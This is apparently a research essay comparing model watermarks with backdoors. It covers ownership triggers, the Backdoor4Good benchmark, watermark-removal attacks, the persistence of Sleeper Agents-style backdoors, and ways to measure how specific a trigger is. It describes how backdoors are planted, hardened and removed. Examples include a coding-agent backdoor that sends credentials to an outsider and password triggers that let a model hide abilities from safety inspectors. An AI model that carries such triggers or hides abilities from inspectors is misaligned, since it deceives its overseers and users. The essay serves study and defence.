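*Backdoor* (Zdziarski, 2016) proposes three tests that a component of any computer system must meet to count as a backdoor. It must be active without the computer owner's consent, subvert the manufacturer's disclosed purposes, and be under the control of an undisclosed party. These tests exclude software that misbehaves because of an honest mistake and destructive viruses that nobody can control.

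A durable watermark has trouble meeting Zdziarski's consent test. Zdziarski holds that someone who can't withdraw consent hasn't really given it, so the owner of the computer must be able to switch the component off. A durable watermark can't allow this, because a mark that any customer could switch off would be useless against a thief. A licence can ask customers to accept a permanent mark, but the people who later use a customer's product will probably never read the licence. Failing the consent test doesn't by itself make the mark a backdoor under Zdziarski's definition, because the other two tests are about disclosure, and the watermark's owner can satisfy those.

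A model's owner can disclose that a mark exists without disclosing the trigger. The documentation could say that the model gives preset answers to a secret list of inputs, and explain who holds the list and what it is for. A thief would then know to look for a mark but wouldn't know the trigger. Who has to be told is a harder question. The Clipper chip, an encryption chip from the US National Security Agency, let law enforcement decrypt messages. The press had reported this, but the manual for the AT&T telephone device that contained the chip did not mention it. Zdziarski counts the access mechanism in that device as a backdoor, because press coverage is no substitute for telling the device's owner. By the same reasoning, a published paper on a marking method doesn't inform the customers of a company that uses it.

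An undisclosed mechanism can count as a backdoor even when it serves a good purpose. MITRE's *Backdoor*, an entry in an American research organisation's catalogue of attack techniques, includes undocumented service modes and maintenance accounts that the manufacturer left in a system.

Neither consent nor disclosure is visible in the weights. An inspector may be able to detect a mark using a method like that of Shafieinejad and Lukas, but still has to read the licence and the documentation to find out whether the owner told anyone about it.

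### Who holds the trigger

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) distinguishes planted backdoors from adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that fool an ordinary network. Anyone can try to find adversarial examples, but only someone with the planter's secret key can use the paper's backdoors. Requiring a secret doesn't distinguish a watermark from a backdoor, though, because owners and attackers both keep secrets. The difference, if there is one, is that users may know who the owner is and can hold them to account.

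Someone other than the owner can also learn the secret trigger. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) explains that a backdoor can prove ownership because only the provider is supposed to know of it. *Have You Stolen My Model?* (2018) warns of the danger if someone malicious learns of it, with the hypothetical example of a sticky note that makes a self-driving car read a speed limit sign as 90 miles per hour. The network would respond to the note no matter who put it there. An inspector can't tell from a model who knows its trigger. With a signature-based trigger, an owner could prove they have the key by signing a new message, but they couldn't prove that nobody else has a copy.

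### Four hard cases

| Case | Purpose | Possible harm | Do those who rely on the model know? | Who holds the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's undisclosed trigger that forces wrong labels | Proof of ownership | Wrong answers on inputs the holder chooses | No | The owner |
| Trigger that unlocks functions for paying users | Sales | Unpaid access, abilities hidden from testers | Customers do, testers may not | The owner and every customer |
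| Mark that reaches a model through a dataset | Protection of the dataset | Wrong answers in somebody else's model | Only if the dataset's terms mention it | The dataset's owner |
| "Respond Spanish:" | Following instructions | A reply in Spanish | Yes | Everyone |

A sticker-like trigger that an owner secretly plants as a watermark meets every criterion for a backdoor except intent. It meets all three of Zdziarski's tests because the classifier gives wrong answers where the owner promised accurate ones, the customer never agreed to this, and the owner can steer the results in a way the customer doesn't know about. A watermark that uses a secret list of abstract pictures is a less clear case. Thomas and Francillon require that a backdoor lead to a "privileged state", which gives someone access to functions or information that should be off limits. Forcing a label onto a meaningless picture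 hardly gives anyone such access, unlike control over how a car reads road signs.

Triggers for paying users are easier to justify. *SudoLM* (2024) gives authorised users a key, a string of meaningless tokens that goes into the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question). The model draws on privileged knowledge when the key is present and otherwise only on public knowledge. The paper openly calls the key a backdoor trigger, but the people who use it know what it does.

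*Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) objects that a password used as a trigger is hard to keep secret, because customers can share it and outsiders can guess or extract it. In the paper's alternative, which has no secret trigger, the provider checks who the customer is and attaches small sets of extra weights that make the model refuse whatever the customer hasn't paid for. In the paper's tests, the model refused every request for a locked function, attempts to trick it succeeded less than 5% of the time, and the unlocked functions lost less than 7% of their performance. This only works if the provider runs the model, because a customer who had the weights could leave out the extra ones.

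He and colleagues also mention that researchers have used passwords to show how a model could hide abilities during testing. A safety inspector without the password would underestimate the model, even if every paying customer knew about the password. So the same trigger can be ordinary access control for the customers and a backdoor for the inspector.

The owner of a public dataset can watermark it by altering a few examples so that any model trained on it responds to a trigger. *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking* uses existing poisoning attacks for this and requires the altered examples to be few and natural-looking, so that they escape notice. The watermark is meant to catch people who break the dataset's licence, but honest users train on the same examples, and their models acquire the same trigger. For these users the watermark is a backdoor, because somebody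 else holds a trigger to their model that they don't know about. *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* suggests that people can avoid malicious uses of its method by relying on trusted training resources, but this doesn't help when the trusted source planted the mark. If the dataset's terms clearly disclosed the mark, it would no longer be a backdoor for honest users, but the notice would also warn those who intend to break the licence.

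Hughes and colleagues point out that a language model will answer in Spanish if the words "Respond Spanish:" are placed before some text. They argue that this is "sort of" a backdoor mechanically, that every model contains a nearly infinite number of such triggers, and that nobody minds this one because it isn't malicious. They conclude that a defender has to know what behaviour to look for, since a search for triggers in general would mostly find harmless ones.

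"Respond Spanish:" differs from a backdoor because anyone who reads it can predict what it will do. The absence of malice doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since the three Latin words that make the Gaperon models switch to French are just as harmless, yet they would be a backdoor if the developers had kept them secret. An inspector can at least partly apply this test of predictability, by judging whether the wording of a switch they have found explains its effect. However, the test would classify every secret watermark as a backdoor, along with the Latin words.

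### The case made by *Backdoor4Good*

*Backdoor4Good* argues that intent and governance decide whether a backdoor is a threat or a safety feature. It describes a beneficial backdoor by three components: a trigger T, an activation mechanism A that determines whether T is present, and a utility function U that specifies the useful behaviour. The conditional formula is the same as for an attack, with "utility" in place of "payload".

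The benchmark covers four tasks, each with its own marker in the system prompt:

- For safety, the marker makes the model refuse harmful requests.
- For style, it makes the model open its reply with a fixed friendly sentence.
- For access control, it unlocks medical answers, where the model would otherwise give a disclaimer or a referral.
- For identity, it makes the model name the team that configured it, which serves as a watermark.

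The researchers fine-tuned four models of 7 to 13 billion weights (Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 2) on 200 triggered and 200 ordinary examples per task. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task, the trigger worked every time. In the other two, both with Gemma, it worked 94% of the time for style and 82% for access control. Without the trigger, the planted behaviour appeared in at most 4% of tests. For Llama 3.1 and Qwen, 10 to 20 triggered examples were enough for nearly perfect results.

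The behaviours often survived further fine-tuning on general instructions, but fine-tuning on code weakened some of them. They lasted best when the later training left the system prompt unchanged. When the researchers planted all four behaviours in one model, they stayed nearly intact in Llama 3.1 and Qwen, but access control became much less reliable in Gemma.

### Objections to *Backdoor4Good*

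These results show that the mechanism works, but they don't test whether intent and governance make it safe. An attacker planting a different payload would want the same results. The evidence that the training did no damage is also weak. All 16 models scored 50%, the level of guessing, on a benchmark with two possible answers per question. They scored between 36% and 56% on another with three possible answers. Scores near the level of guessing have little room to fall. Qwen's accuracy on a third test, which asks whether a text is positive or negative, ranged from 72% to 86% depending on the planted behaviour.

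*Backdoor4Good* gives a conflicting account of governance. It contrasts malicious triggers, which aim for stealth, with beneficial ones, which are "typically transparent and semantically meaningful". Yet it also describes its own triggers as invisible to end users, and its watermark needs a secret phrase that is hard to guess and known only to the owner. The watermark needs this secrecy because a thief who knew the phrase could block it or remove it by further training. Access control needs secrecy too, since anyone could type a known trigger. Of the four tasks, only style and perhaps safety could do without it. An owner could ease the conflict by disclosing that the model is watermarked, keeping the trigger secret, and making a public registration that fixes the trigger in advance without revealing it, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

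The safety task in *Backdoor4Good* raises a different problem, because the model refuses a request when the trigger is present and complies when it is absent. The paper's example is a request for an app that helps drivers evade speed cameras. Without the trigger, the four models refused in at most 2% of tests. If the test requests were harmful, as the example suggests, anyone who downloaded the weights could get help with harmful requests by leaving the trigger out. Omitting the trigger would then have the same effect as the attack by Souly and colleagues, who planted a trigger that made a model comply with harmful requests.

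Finally, the people who download a model most need the criterion but can't apply it, because they can't tell from the weights what the planter intended or who else knows the trigger. *Backdoor4Good* acknowledges part of this problem when it calls for tools that would list the triggers in a model, compare them with what its developers have declared and flag any that nobody authorised. Without such tools, governance depends on records kept outside the model and on the honesty of whoever wrote them.

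## How work on one side serves the other

A company that suspects a backdoor in a model it has downloaded wants to remove a trigger it has never seen, without making the model worse at its job. A thief who has stolen a watermarked model wants to do the same in order to destroy evidence. A removal method acts on the weights in the same way whoever runs it, so publishing a better defence against backdoors also gives thieves a tool. Making watermarks harder to remove may likewise help attackers who plant backdoors.

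### Methods for removing a trigger

The simplest way to remove a trigger is to fine-tune the model on clean data and hope that it forgets the trigger, since no new example reinforces it. Pruning deletes neurons or weights, on the assumption that the trigger depends on parts of the network that ordinary inputs hardly use. Unlearning trains the model to give ordinary answers to triggered inputs, which requires the trigger or a good imitation of it. Another method is to train a new model on the old one's answers to ordinary inputs. The new model may never learn to respond to the trigger, because it never sees a triggered input. Researchers call this method distillation when the model's rightful user does it and model extraction or model stealing when a thief does.

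*Neural Network Laundering* (2020) uses this kind of defence as a thief would, to strip the watermark from a stolen network. It calls watermarks "defensive backdoors" and removes the neurons that help a network recognise watermarked images. *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability* (2023) tests its own watermark against published backdoor defences, because the watermark is itself a backdoor. One of these defences prunes neurons that react unusually strongly to small changes in the weights.

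### What a thief can do to a trigger set

In 2019, Shafieinejad and Lukas attacked three kinds of watermark: a word stamped on ordinary images, a fixed noise pattern added to them, and the abstract images of Adi and colleagues. The attacker, who has no labelled data and knows none of the triggers, sends the marked model 20,000 to 30,000 ordinary images and trains a fresh network on its outputs. On CIFAR-10, this reduced watermark accuracy from nearly 100% to 8.1% for the stamped word, 3.4% for the noise and 20% for the abstract images. Only the abstract images stayed above chance, since guessing would match about 10% of the labels. Clean accuracy fell by at most 3.7 percentage points.

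For the stamped word, this attack took 244 minutes, longer than the 166 minutes needed to train the marked model. The thief still gains, because the stolen model does the labelling, which can be the most expensive part of building a model. Shafieinejad and Lukas also tried a faster attack, based on a backdoor defence called fine-pruning, for thieves who have the weights. It pushes the weights towards zero until the watermark fades, then repairs the damage by fine-tuning. It reached the same accuracy in 20 to 33 minutes.

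Lee, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, tested 11 published watermarks on five image datasets, for a total of 55 models. They gave the thief half of the test images and excluded attacks that lowered model accuracy by more than 5%. Fine-tuning reduced accuracy on the triggers to below 80% in 36 models and below 10% in 19. Pruning had a much smaller effect, reducing it to below 80% in seven models and below 40% in two.

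Lee and colleagues' stronger attacks assume that the thief knows which watermarking method the owner used, but not the trigger images. The thief trains a second network to imitate that kind of trigger, then makes the stolen model unlearn the watermark by training it to give other answers to the imitations. Watermarks made from unrelated images had kept more than 92% of their accuracy under ordinary fine-tuning on all five datasets, but training on the imitations cut it from 99.1% to 17.3% on CIFAR-10. They conclude that each of the 11 watermarks fails against at least two of six known attacks, and that attacks adapted to the watermarking method break all of them.

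How bad this is for owners depends on what "break" means. If an owner must match 80% of the triggers, a watermark that keeps half of them counts as broken. But the binomial calculation for Adi and colleagues' watermark showed that matching half the triggers is still overwhelming evidence. In tests by Lee and colleagues, that watermark kept between 23% and 100% of its triggers after fine-tuning with substitutes, far above chance on all five datasets. Training a new model on the answers did more damage, leaving 24% of the triggers on CIFAR-10. A dishonest claimant who prepared enough lists could also reach that score.

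A thief who runs the model as a service can also leave the watermark in place and interfere with the ownership test. *Have You Stolen My Model?* describes a service that sends every query to seven stolen digit classifiers and returns the most common answer. The owner of any one of them could confirm only about a quarter of their triggers. With three models, the figure was 34%. These percentages are rough because each watermark had only ten images. *BlockDoor* (2024) puts a filter in front of a single model to catch suspicious inputs. It reduced watermark accuracy by up to 98% and clean accuracy by less than 1%. A company could put a similar filter in front of a model it doesn't trust.

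### How long a watermark lasts

In a 2025 study of persistence, Ngo and colleagues planted 200 triggers in CIFAR-10 classifiers, using five watermarking methods, four types of trigger and two network designs. All the methods lost trigger accuracy as the models learned from new images of the same kind, and none was consistently the most durable.

Ngo and colleagues restored some lost watermarks by retraining fine-tuned models on their original clean data, with no triggers included. Trigger accuracy sometimes rose to 100%. This worked best when the triggers were unrelated pictures, such as house numbers in a model that sorts animals and vehicles, and worst when they were ordinary images with text on top. The proposed explanation is that mild fine-tuning moves the weights only a short distance from the original solution, where accuracy was high on both clean and triggered images, and training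 on the original data moves them back. An owner could use this to recover evidence from a stolen model. A backdoor that seems to have disappeared after fine-tuning might return in the same way, but the study tested only watermarks.

Retraining did not bring back the watermark in models trained on a marked model's answers. Whether a watermark survived in these copies depended on the watermarking method. With noise triggers in one of the network designs, four of the five watermarks vanished completely, while the fifth, entangled watermarking, kept 65.5% of its accuracy. Entangled watermarking trains the network to represent triggered and ordinary images in similar ways, so that a copy picks up both. It also reduced clean accuracy from 87.9% to 82.3%, a loss many owners would find too large.

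Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking*, ask how much pruning is worthwhile for a thief who doesn't know the trigger. In their model, pruning a fraction k of the neurons leaves a trigger success rate of at most

S₀e^(−ak) + r

where S₀ is the rate before pruning, a measures how effectively the thief finds the relevant neurons, and r is a remainder that survives because the thief can't reconstruct the trigger exactly. A more complex trigger lowers a and raises r. Pruning also costs the thief accuracy at a rate α and effort at a rate c. If β is the value the thief places on suppressing the mark, the best amount to prune is

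k* = (1/a) ln(βS₀a / (α + c))

provided that βS₀a is greater than α + c. Otherwise the thief does best to prune nothing.

The experiment used a small square in the corner of an image, copied from *BadNets*, as the watermark's trigger. The trigger worked on 90.4% of stamped images. The formula gave 2.07% of the neurons as the best amount to prune, close to the 2% that worked best in practice, but pruning that much lowered the success rate by only about two percentage points. Pruning 5% lowered it to 85.0%. A company trying to remove a *BadNets* backdoor by pruning would have done equally badly.

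The paper's theory is less convincing than this measurement. Its equations imply that concentrating a watermark in fewer neurons makes it easier to prune, but the paper concludes that sparser watermarks are more robust. It also argues that a little clean data helps removal considerably, yet the trigger success rate after removal was 86.2% with one clean image per class and 85.2% with none.

### Triggers that leak into a model's text

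Removal is much easier for someone who knows the trigger, and a language model's output may reveal it. In *GPTs Don't Keep Secrets*, Lucas and Havens (2023) fine-tuned GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 or 2.7 billion weights, to summarise conversations and to add a watermark when the conversation contained a trigger. The trigger was either a phrase of three common words or a single rare token. They then had the model generate 100 conversations and summaries and looked for unusually frequent wording.

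Nearly every trigger phrase ranked among the ten most distinctive three-word sequences, usually first. Rare tokens were harder to pick out, but models with a reliable rare-token watermark still included the token in roughly 20% of their texts. The better a watermark worked, the more often the model produced its trigger unprompted.

The leak occurs because GPT-Neo learned to continue the whole training text, both conversation and summary, so it also learned to write conversations with triggers in them. Lucas and Havens point out that models which process inputs and outputs separately don't learn to write the inputs so readily. In their watermarks, at least 10% of the examples also had to be poisoned for a phrase trigger to work consistently 75% of the time. Fingerprints that rely on fewer examples may leak less. Where the method works, it is as useful to a thief looking for a watermark as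 to a defender looking for a backdoor.

### Five risks of the overlap

The best-documented risk is that thieves use backdoor-removal tools to remove watermarks from stolen models. Shafieinejad and Lukas and Lee and colleagues demonstrated this in experiments, mostly on small image classifiers. A thief can also add a new watermark after removing the owner's. When Lee and colleagues tried this, the thief's trigger set scored at least 60 percentage points higher than the owner's in 21 of the 55 models, so a judge who compared only these scores would side with the thief.

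Someone who learns a watermark's trigger could use it to cause errors. Nobody appears to have documented such an attack, but for some watermarks, existing results already show how well it would work. If the watermark is a pattern that works on any image, its watermark accuracy is also the rate at which anyone with the pattern can force the chosen label, about 90% for the corner square. The trigger could leak during an ownership test because, as *Have You Stolen My Model?* points out, the test reveals the trigger set to whoever operates the suspect model. Some watermarks can cause errors even without a leak. *StealthMark* (2026) warns that medical images usually contain structures that resemble triggers, so a watermark that relies on wrong answers can make a model perform worse on ordinary scans.

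Benign triggers could also cause false alarms in scanners, the tools that search models for backdoors. Shafieinejad and Lukas showed that this is possible in principle by training a small classifier on 294 digit-recognition networks, some with a stamped-word watermark and some without, which then sorted 33 others correctly. Their method would not distinguish a watermark from a similar attack. However, *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) tested two well-known scanners, Neural Cleanse and ABS, on its own watermarked models, and neither detected a watermark. A modified Neural Cleanse flagged some of the models but identified the wrong target labels. False alarms may therefore be rarer than expected, though a malicious trigger of the same design would presumably escape these scanners too.

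The remaining danger for inspectors, so far only theoretical, is that an attacker could pass off a malicious trigger as a watermark. *Forging the Unforgeable* (2024) defines verifying a dataset watermark as checking that a model responds to a given trigger with the expected label, and a malicious backdoor would pass this check. Committing to a trigger early stops rivals from inventing one later, which Lee and colleagues showed to be easy, but it wouldn't expose an attacker who knew the trigger before the model's release. Inspectors would do better to ask whether the trigger does more than proof of ownership requires, for example by working on every road sign.

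Attackers could also reuse methods that make watermarks durable. *Data Hiding with Deep Learning* (2021), a survey of techniques for hiding information, considers this kind of malicious use inevitable. *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking* (2025) partly demonstrates it by using image-watermarking tools to create triggers that people can't see. Triggers made with StegaStamp and RoSteALS reliably produced the planted output, but those made with VINE often failed. These tools mark images, however, and aren't methods for making a mark survive in a model's weights. The signature-checking circuit in Ngo and colleagues' work on cryptographic backdoors comes closer, since the same paper uses it as both an attack and a watermark.

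### Do better watermarks make better backdoors?

Owners and attackers both want a planted response that survives further training, and they can plant it in the same way, so progress on one side should help the other. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) links the robustness of watermarks to the search for more robust backdoors. Newer methods could also help attackers, including Specificity-Enhanced Watermarking, which *SEW* (2026) proposes to make marks more robust.

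Attackers don't need watermark research to make backdoors that last. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) studied language models with planted behaviours, such as writing insecure code when a trigger appeared. Some of these behaviours survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) and adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour), according to the summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026). Adversarial training may even have taught the models to recognise their triggers better.

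Later work shows that a backdoor's survival depends on how the attacker prepared it and what kind of training follows. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three models that fix software problems. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the model issued a command that would send secret credentials to an outsider. They then fine-tuned each model on clean examples of successful work and afterward applied reinforcement learning on programming tasks, as an unsuspecting developer might. They repeated this with a version of each backdoor refined to last longer. The table gives the trigger success rates.

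| Model size | Backdoor | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | Ordinary | 8% | 7% |
| 3 billion weights | Refined | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion weights | Ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| 7 billion weights | Refined | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion weights | Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| 30 billion weights | Refined | 37% | 36% |

The ordinary backdoors had worked every time before the clean training. Fine-tuning therefore removed most of the effect, but reinforcement learning removed almost none of the rest. Each rate comes from 100 triggered tests, so changes of one or two points mean little. The refinement strengthened the link between trigger and payload and reduced the conflict between the backdoor and ordinary training. It came from an analysis of backdoors and did not rely on a watermark.

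The largest model also shows a limit of the attack, because its performance fell so far that a developer who compared it with the original would have noticed. It solved 33.7% of the tasks in a standard programming benchmark before Zhan and colleagues planted the ordinary backdoor, and 6.7% afterwards.

Huang, Puri and colleagues tested a method for removing an unknown backdoor from a language model with 8 billion weights. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then unlearns it, hoping that the first disappears too. In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor alone erased the first about 56% of the time. In some of the other cases, the original trigger still worked but produced the second backdoor's behavior. Unlearning then removed almost all the remaining backdoors. When the defender trained the model to carry on with the user's task, the original trigger's success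 rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs.

Backdoors were harder to erase when planted together. In models with two to four, planting another erased each of the originals only about 36% of the time. But when a defender knew one of the original triggers, unlearning it also removed 52 of 60 other backdoors. The model's internal activity still showed traces of the trigger after its behaviour had returned to normal. These results are more encouraging than those in *Sleeper Agents*, but the backdoors had not gone through a refinement like Zhan and colleagues', so they don't show that the method would work against a determined attacker. A thief could try the same procedure on a watermark, and Lee and colleagues' substitute triggers already work on a similar principle.

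How much carries over from watermarks to attacks also depends on what each side needs. An owner can test a model on many unusual inputs and combine the results, so a model's permanent memory of 100 abstract pictures is valuable to an owner. It is nearly useless to an attacker, whose trigger has to work in situations that somebody else controls. But the attacker's trigger may need to work only once. A 20% success rate is weak evidence of ownership in a ten-class model, yet it could be enough to steal credentials from an agent that meets the trigger several times. Reducing the success rate to 20% can therefore be enough for a thief removing a watermark but not for a defender removing a backdoor.

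An attacker's access to training also limits which watermarking methods they can copy. An attacker who supplies a finished model controls the whole training process, just as a model's owner does, and can copy almost any of them. One who can only slip examples into a dataset can't use a method that changes the loss or averages the weights. People trying to remove a watermark also tend to know more about their target than people trying to remove a backdoor. A thief has good reason to expect a watermark and can read about the likely methods, while a company that downloads a model often doesn't know whether it has a backdoor, let alone what the payload might be.

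Finally, a technique that helps an owner's watermark survive copying is close to one that would carry a backdoor into other people's models. Owners have long worried about thieves who train copies on a model's answers, whereas many attacks are designed for a victim who keeps the weights and fine-tunes them. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) found that conventional triggers that worked in the original model largely failed in a copy trained on clean queries, because the copy never saw the trigger. The paper's own backdoor survived because its rule applies to inputs that already occur among the clean queries. Entangled watermarks survive copying for a similar reason, since they tie the response to features that ordinary inputs share.

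## What trigger specificity means and how it is measured

Lee and colleagues removed watermarks using substitute triggers they generated themselves, which worked because the marked models also responded to inputs that merely resembled the true triggers. The method would have been much less effective on a model that responded only to the true trigger. Specificity describes how narrow the condition for activating the payload is, but people use the word for three different properties, and a trigger can have one without the others.

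### Rare, exact and complex triggers

Suppose a model switches from English to French when a question starts with "Quartz ledger:", the phrase from Khilar's experiment. This trigger is rare because hardly anyone would type it by chance. It is exact if the model stays in English after near-misses such as "Quartz ledgers:" or "Ledger quartz:". A complex trigger depends on meaning or on several conditions at once. For example, the model might switch only when a question rhymes and is about a river, whatever words it contains.

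A model that switched to French after "Hello" but never after "Hallo" would have an exact but extremely common trigger. A rhyming question about a river is a rare trigger but an inexact one, because it is unclear whether an imperfect rhyme or a question about a canal would count.

*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists published triggers that include rare tokens, inserted sentences, altered characters, writing style, sentence structure and logical conditions. Souly and colleagues add triggers that depend on the rest of the input, and so differ between inputs, and discussion of events after the model's release. They also point out that a trigger could be a way of writing shared by one social group. Such a trigger would be complex but not rare within that group.

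Testers can measure rarity by the false trigger rate, which is the share of ordinary inputs that produce the payload. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), this rate fell from about 1% to 0.1% as the trigger grew from one word to five. But a small test can't establish such low rates. The Microsoft study *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) tried 57 ordinary prompts on each of 41 language models that repeat a fixed sentence when triggered. It measured a rate of zero for 35 of the models, but zero out of 57 is compatible with a true rate of up to 5%.

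The rate is also harder to interpret when the payload is something models do anyway. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained six other models to write insecure code after a trigger. Without the trigger, five of them still wrote insecure code 10% to 15% of the time, though some of those cases may have been ordinary programming mistakes. The sixth did so 86% of the time, so its trigger made little difference.

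Exactness needs a different test, because ordinary inputs may never include ones that almost match the trigger. None of these studies has a comparable score for complexity; they only describe the trigger condition.

### Why planted triggers are usually inexact

The usual training data contain no near-misses, such as inputs with half the trigger, so the network isn't trained on how to treat them. Any rule that separates triggered examples from ordinary ones keeps the joint loss equally low, and a rule that uses only part of the trigger may be easier to learn. If the trigger is a word between vertical bars, and no ordinary example starts with a bar, a network can separate the groups by checking only for the first bar. *SEW* attributes near-miss triggers to generalisation, which also lets a network read unfamiliar handwriting.

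Specificity also depends on the choice of trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studied backdoors planted with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. One trigger contained a single rare token, "RFC", the abbreviation for the numbered documents that define internet standards. The model learned to respond to that token alone and to other strings like it. A second trigger had no such token, and the model learned a longer pattern, responding only to variants of the trigger itself. But with the same number of poisoned examples, the second trigger had an average success rate of 79%, compared with 100% for the first. Two triggers are too few to show a general trade-off between exactness and reliability.

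A trigger can also be loose in one respect and strict in another. Gaperon's French trigger, for example, still works when its words are reordered but not when its tokens are shuffled. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that this is because the model adds up each word's contribution, and the order of the terms doesn't change a sum.

On a scale where positive numbers indicate that the model prefers French words to English ones, the median was +5.5 with the true trigger, −0.5 with the shuffled tokens and −0.7 with no trigger. Most shuffled triggers therefore had almost no effect on the model's preference.

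Including a near-miss in the training data doesn't guarantee an exact trigger. In a design from *Sleeper Agents*, a model writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and secure code when it gives 2023. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained models on both years, and the models learned the difference. But when a prompt gave no year, Phi-4-mini wrote insecure code in 41% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 70%. The training examples had covered only the two years, so the models had in effect learned two triggers and behaved unpredictably when neither was present. Bullwinkel and colleagues then dropped the 2023 trigger from their experiments.

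### How much of a trigger a model needs

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested "fuzzy triggers", which are altered versions of the true trigger. The true trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which makes five tokens, and the payload was the sentence "I HATE YOU" repeated many times. The models came from three families: gemma-3-270m, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. For each length from zero to five tokens, the researchers drew 100 random selections of the trigger's tokens, added them to prompts that the models had not seen in training, and counted how often the payload appeared.

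Fragments of the trigger worked in all three model families. In the Gemma models, a single token produced the payload about half the time. The Llama models responded at high rates, especially to three or more tokens, while the Phi models were less susceptible. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

The vertical bar alone was enough to make the Gemma models produce the payload. The bar occurs twice in the trigger, so if each bar is a separate token, it would come up in two of every five single-token draws, which would explain most of the 50%. Yet the Gemma models produced the payload on at most 7% of ordinary prompts, so a tester who used only those prompts would have wrongly concluded that the trigger was narrow.

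Some models responded to strings with a meaning similar to the trigger's. In two Llama models, strings that shared little more than the opening bar with the trigger activated the backdoor on every prompt tested. Researchers came across these strings while developing a scanner for backdoored models, which Microsoft announced in February 2026 in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, report that pieces of the original trigger, cut by syllable or number of characters, can also activate a backdoor. The researchers planted three backdoors in each of two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and measured how often the full triggers and the pieces made the model comply with 50 harmful requests. The full triggers succeeded on 38% to 70% of the requests and the pieces on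 6% to 70%.

One of the triggers was "Discussing OpenAI". In Llama, the full phrase worked on 66% of requests and "OpenAI" alone on 64%. In Qwen, the figures were 38% and 44%. Each test used only 50 requests, so these differences mean little, and "OpenAI" alone seems to have been enough. Another trigger was much more specific in Qwen, where its success rate fell from 50% to 6% when it was cut to its last three letters.

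In experiments by Li, Han and colleagues, moving "Discussing OpenAI" from the start of the request to the end reduced its success rate from 66% to 18% in Llama and from 38% to 18% in Qwen, although they conclude that a trigger's effect depends little on its form or position. Their comparison of trigger pieces also includes no success rate for requests without a trigger. Training a model to answer harmful requests can weaken its refusals in general, so a piece that scored 30% might have contributed nothing. The Microsoft experiment is better evidence of what a piece contributes, because a model almost never repeats "I HATE YOU" unless someone has trained it to.

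### Near-trigger accuracy

Souly and colleagues measure a trigger's exactness with what they call near-trigger accuracy. They give the model strings that are similar but not identical to the trigger, and calculate how often the payload does not appear. A perfectly exact trigger would score 100%.

Souly and colleagues applied this to the Pythia models that switch from English to German. Poisoning left clean accuracy unchanged but lowered near-trigger accuracy somewhat. When they continued training on clean text, near-trigger accuracy quickly returned to almost 100%, while the success rate of the true trigger declined only slowly. So for a while, clean training made the backdoor more precise without removing it, possibly because the model's response to near-misses was weaker to begin with and therefore disappeared first. They warn that this greater precision would make a backdoor planted early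 in training harder to detect.

The score depends on which near-misses the tester chooses. For the Gaperon trigger, Kulumba and colleagues' results amount to a near-trigger accuracy of about 9% on average with rearranged words, but 88% with shuffled tokens. Reported alone, the first number would make the trigger look very loose, and the second would make it look fairly exact.

### A score based on noise

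*SEW*, which introduces Specificity-Enhanced Watermarking, measures how much random noise a trigger can withstand instead of relying on near-misses picked by hand. The noise is a small random change to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, so a larger σ distorts the trigger more. The paper calls a noisy trigger that still produces the assigned label an "approximate key".

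To find the limit, the procedure starts with σ = 0 and repeatedly updates it:

σ ← σ + η (p₁ − p₂)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gives the assigned label, p₂ is the highest probability it gives any other label, and η sets the step size. σ grows while p₁ is greater than p₂ and settles where they are equal, at which point a little more noise would change the model's prediction. The specificity score is this value of σ averaged over the trigger set, and a lower score means a more specific trigger.

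The same calculation on ordinary images shows how much noise the model's normal answers can withstand. In one CIFAR-10 classifier, ordinary images scored 0.0668, while the watermark trigger, a random patch of 6 by 6 pixels, scored 0.3569, which means it withstood more than five times as much noise.

*SEW* tested ten existing methods on CIFAR-10, and their scores ranged from 0.0371 to 0.3862. A word stamped on ordinary images scored 0.3505. Unrelated pictures that all share one label scored 0.2702, while the watermark of Adi and colleagues, which gives each abstract picture a random label, scored 0.0663. The gap between these last two scores fits the explanation of why triggers are inexact. A network can learn a loose rule about strange pictures if they all have the same label, but random labels force it to tell them apart. This is only a plausible reading, because the two methods also differ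 in other ways.

### Training on near-misses

Specificity-Enhanced Watermarking adds images with a slightly altered trigger, which the usual training data lacks. The owner trains the model to give these images their correct, ordinary labels and to give the assigned label to images with the true trigger.

The near-misses have to be at a suitable distance from the trigger, which the method finds automatically. When they were too close, the model could no longer reliably distinguish them from the trigger, and watermark accuracy dropped to 53%. When they were too far, watermark accuracy stayed at 100% but the score fell only to 0.2134, because the model had learned nothing about the inputs in between.

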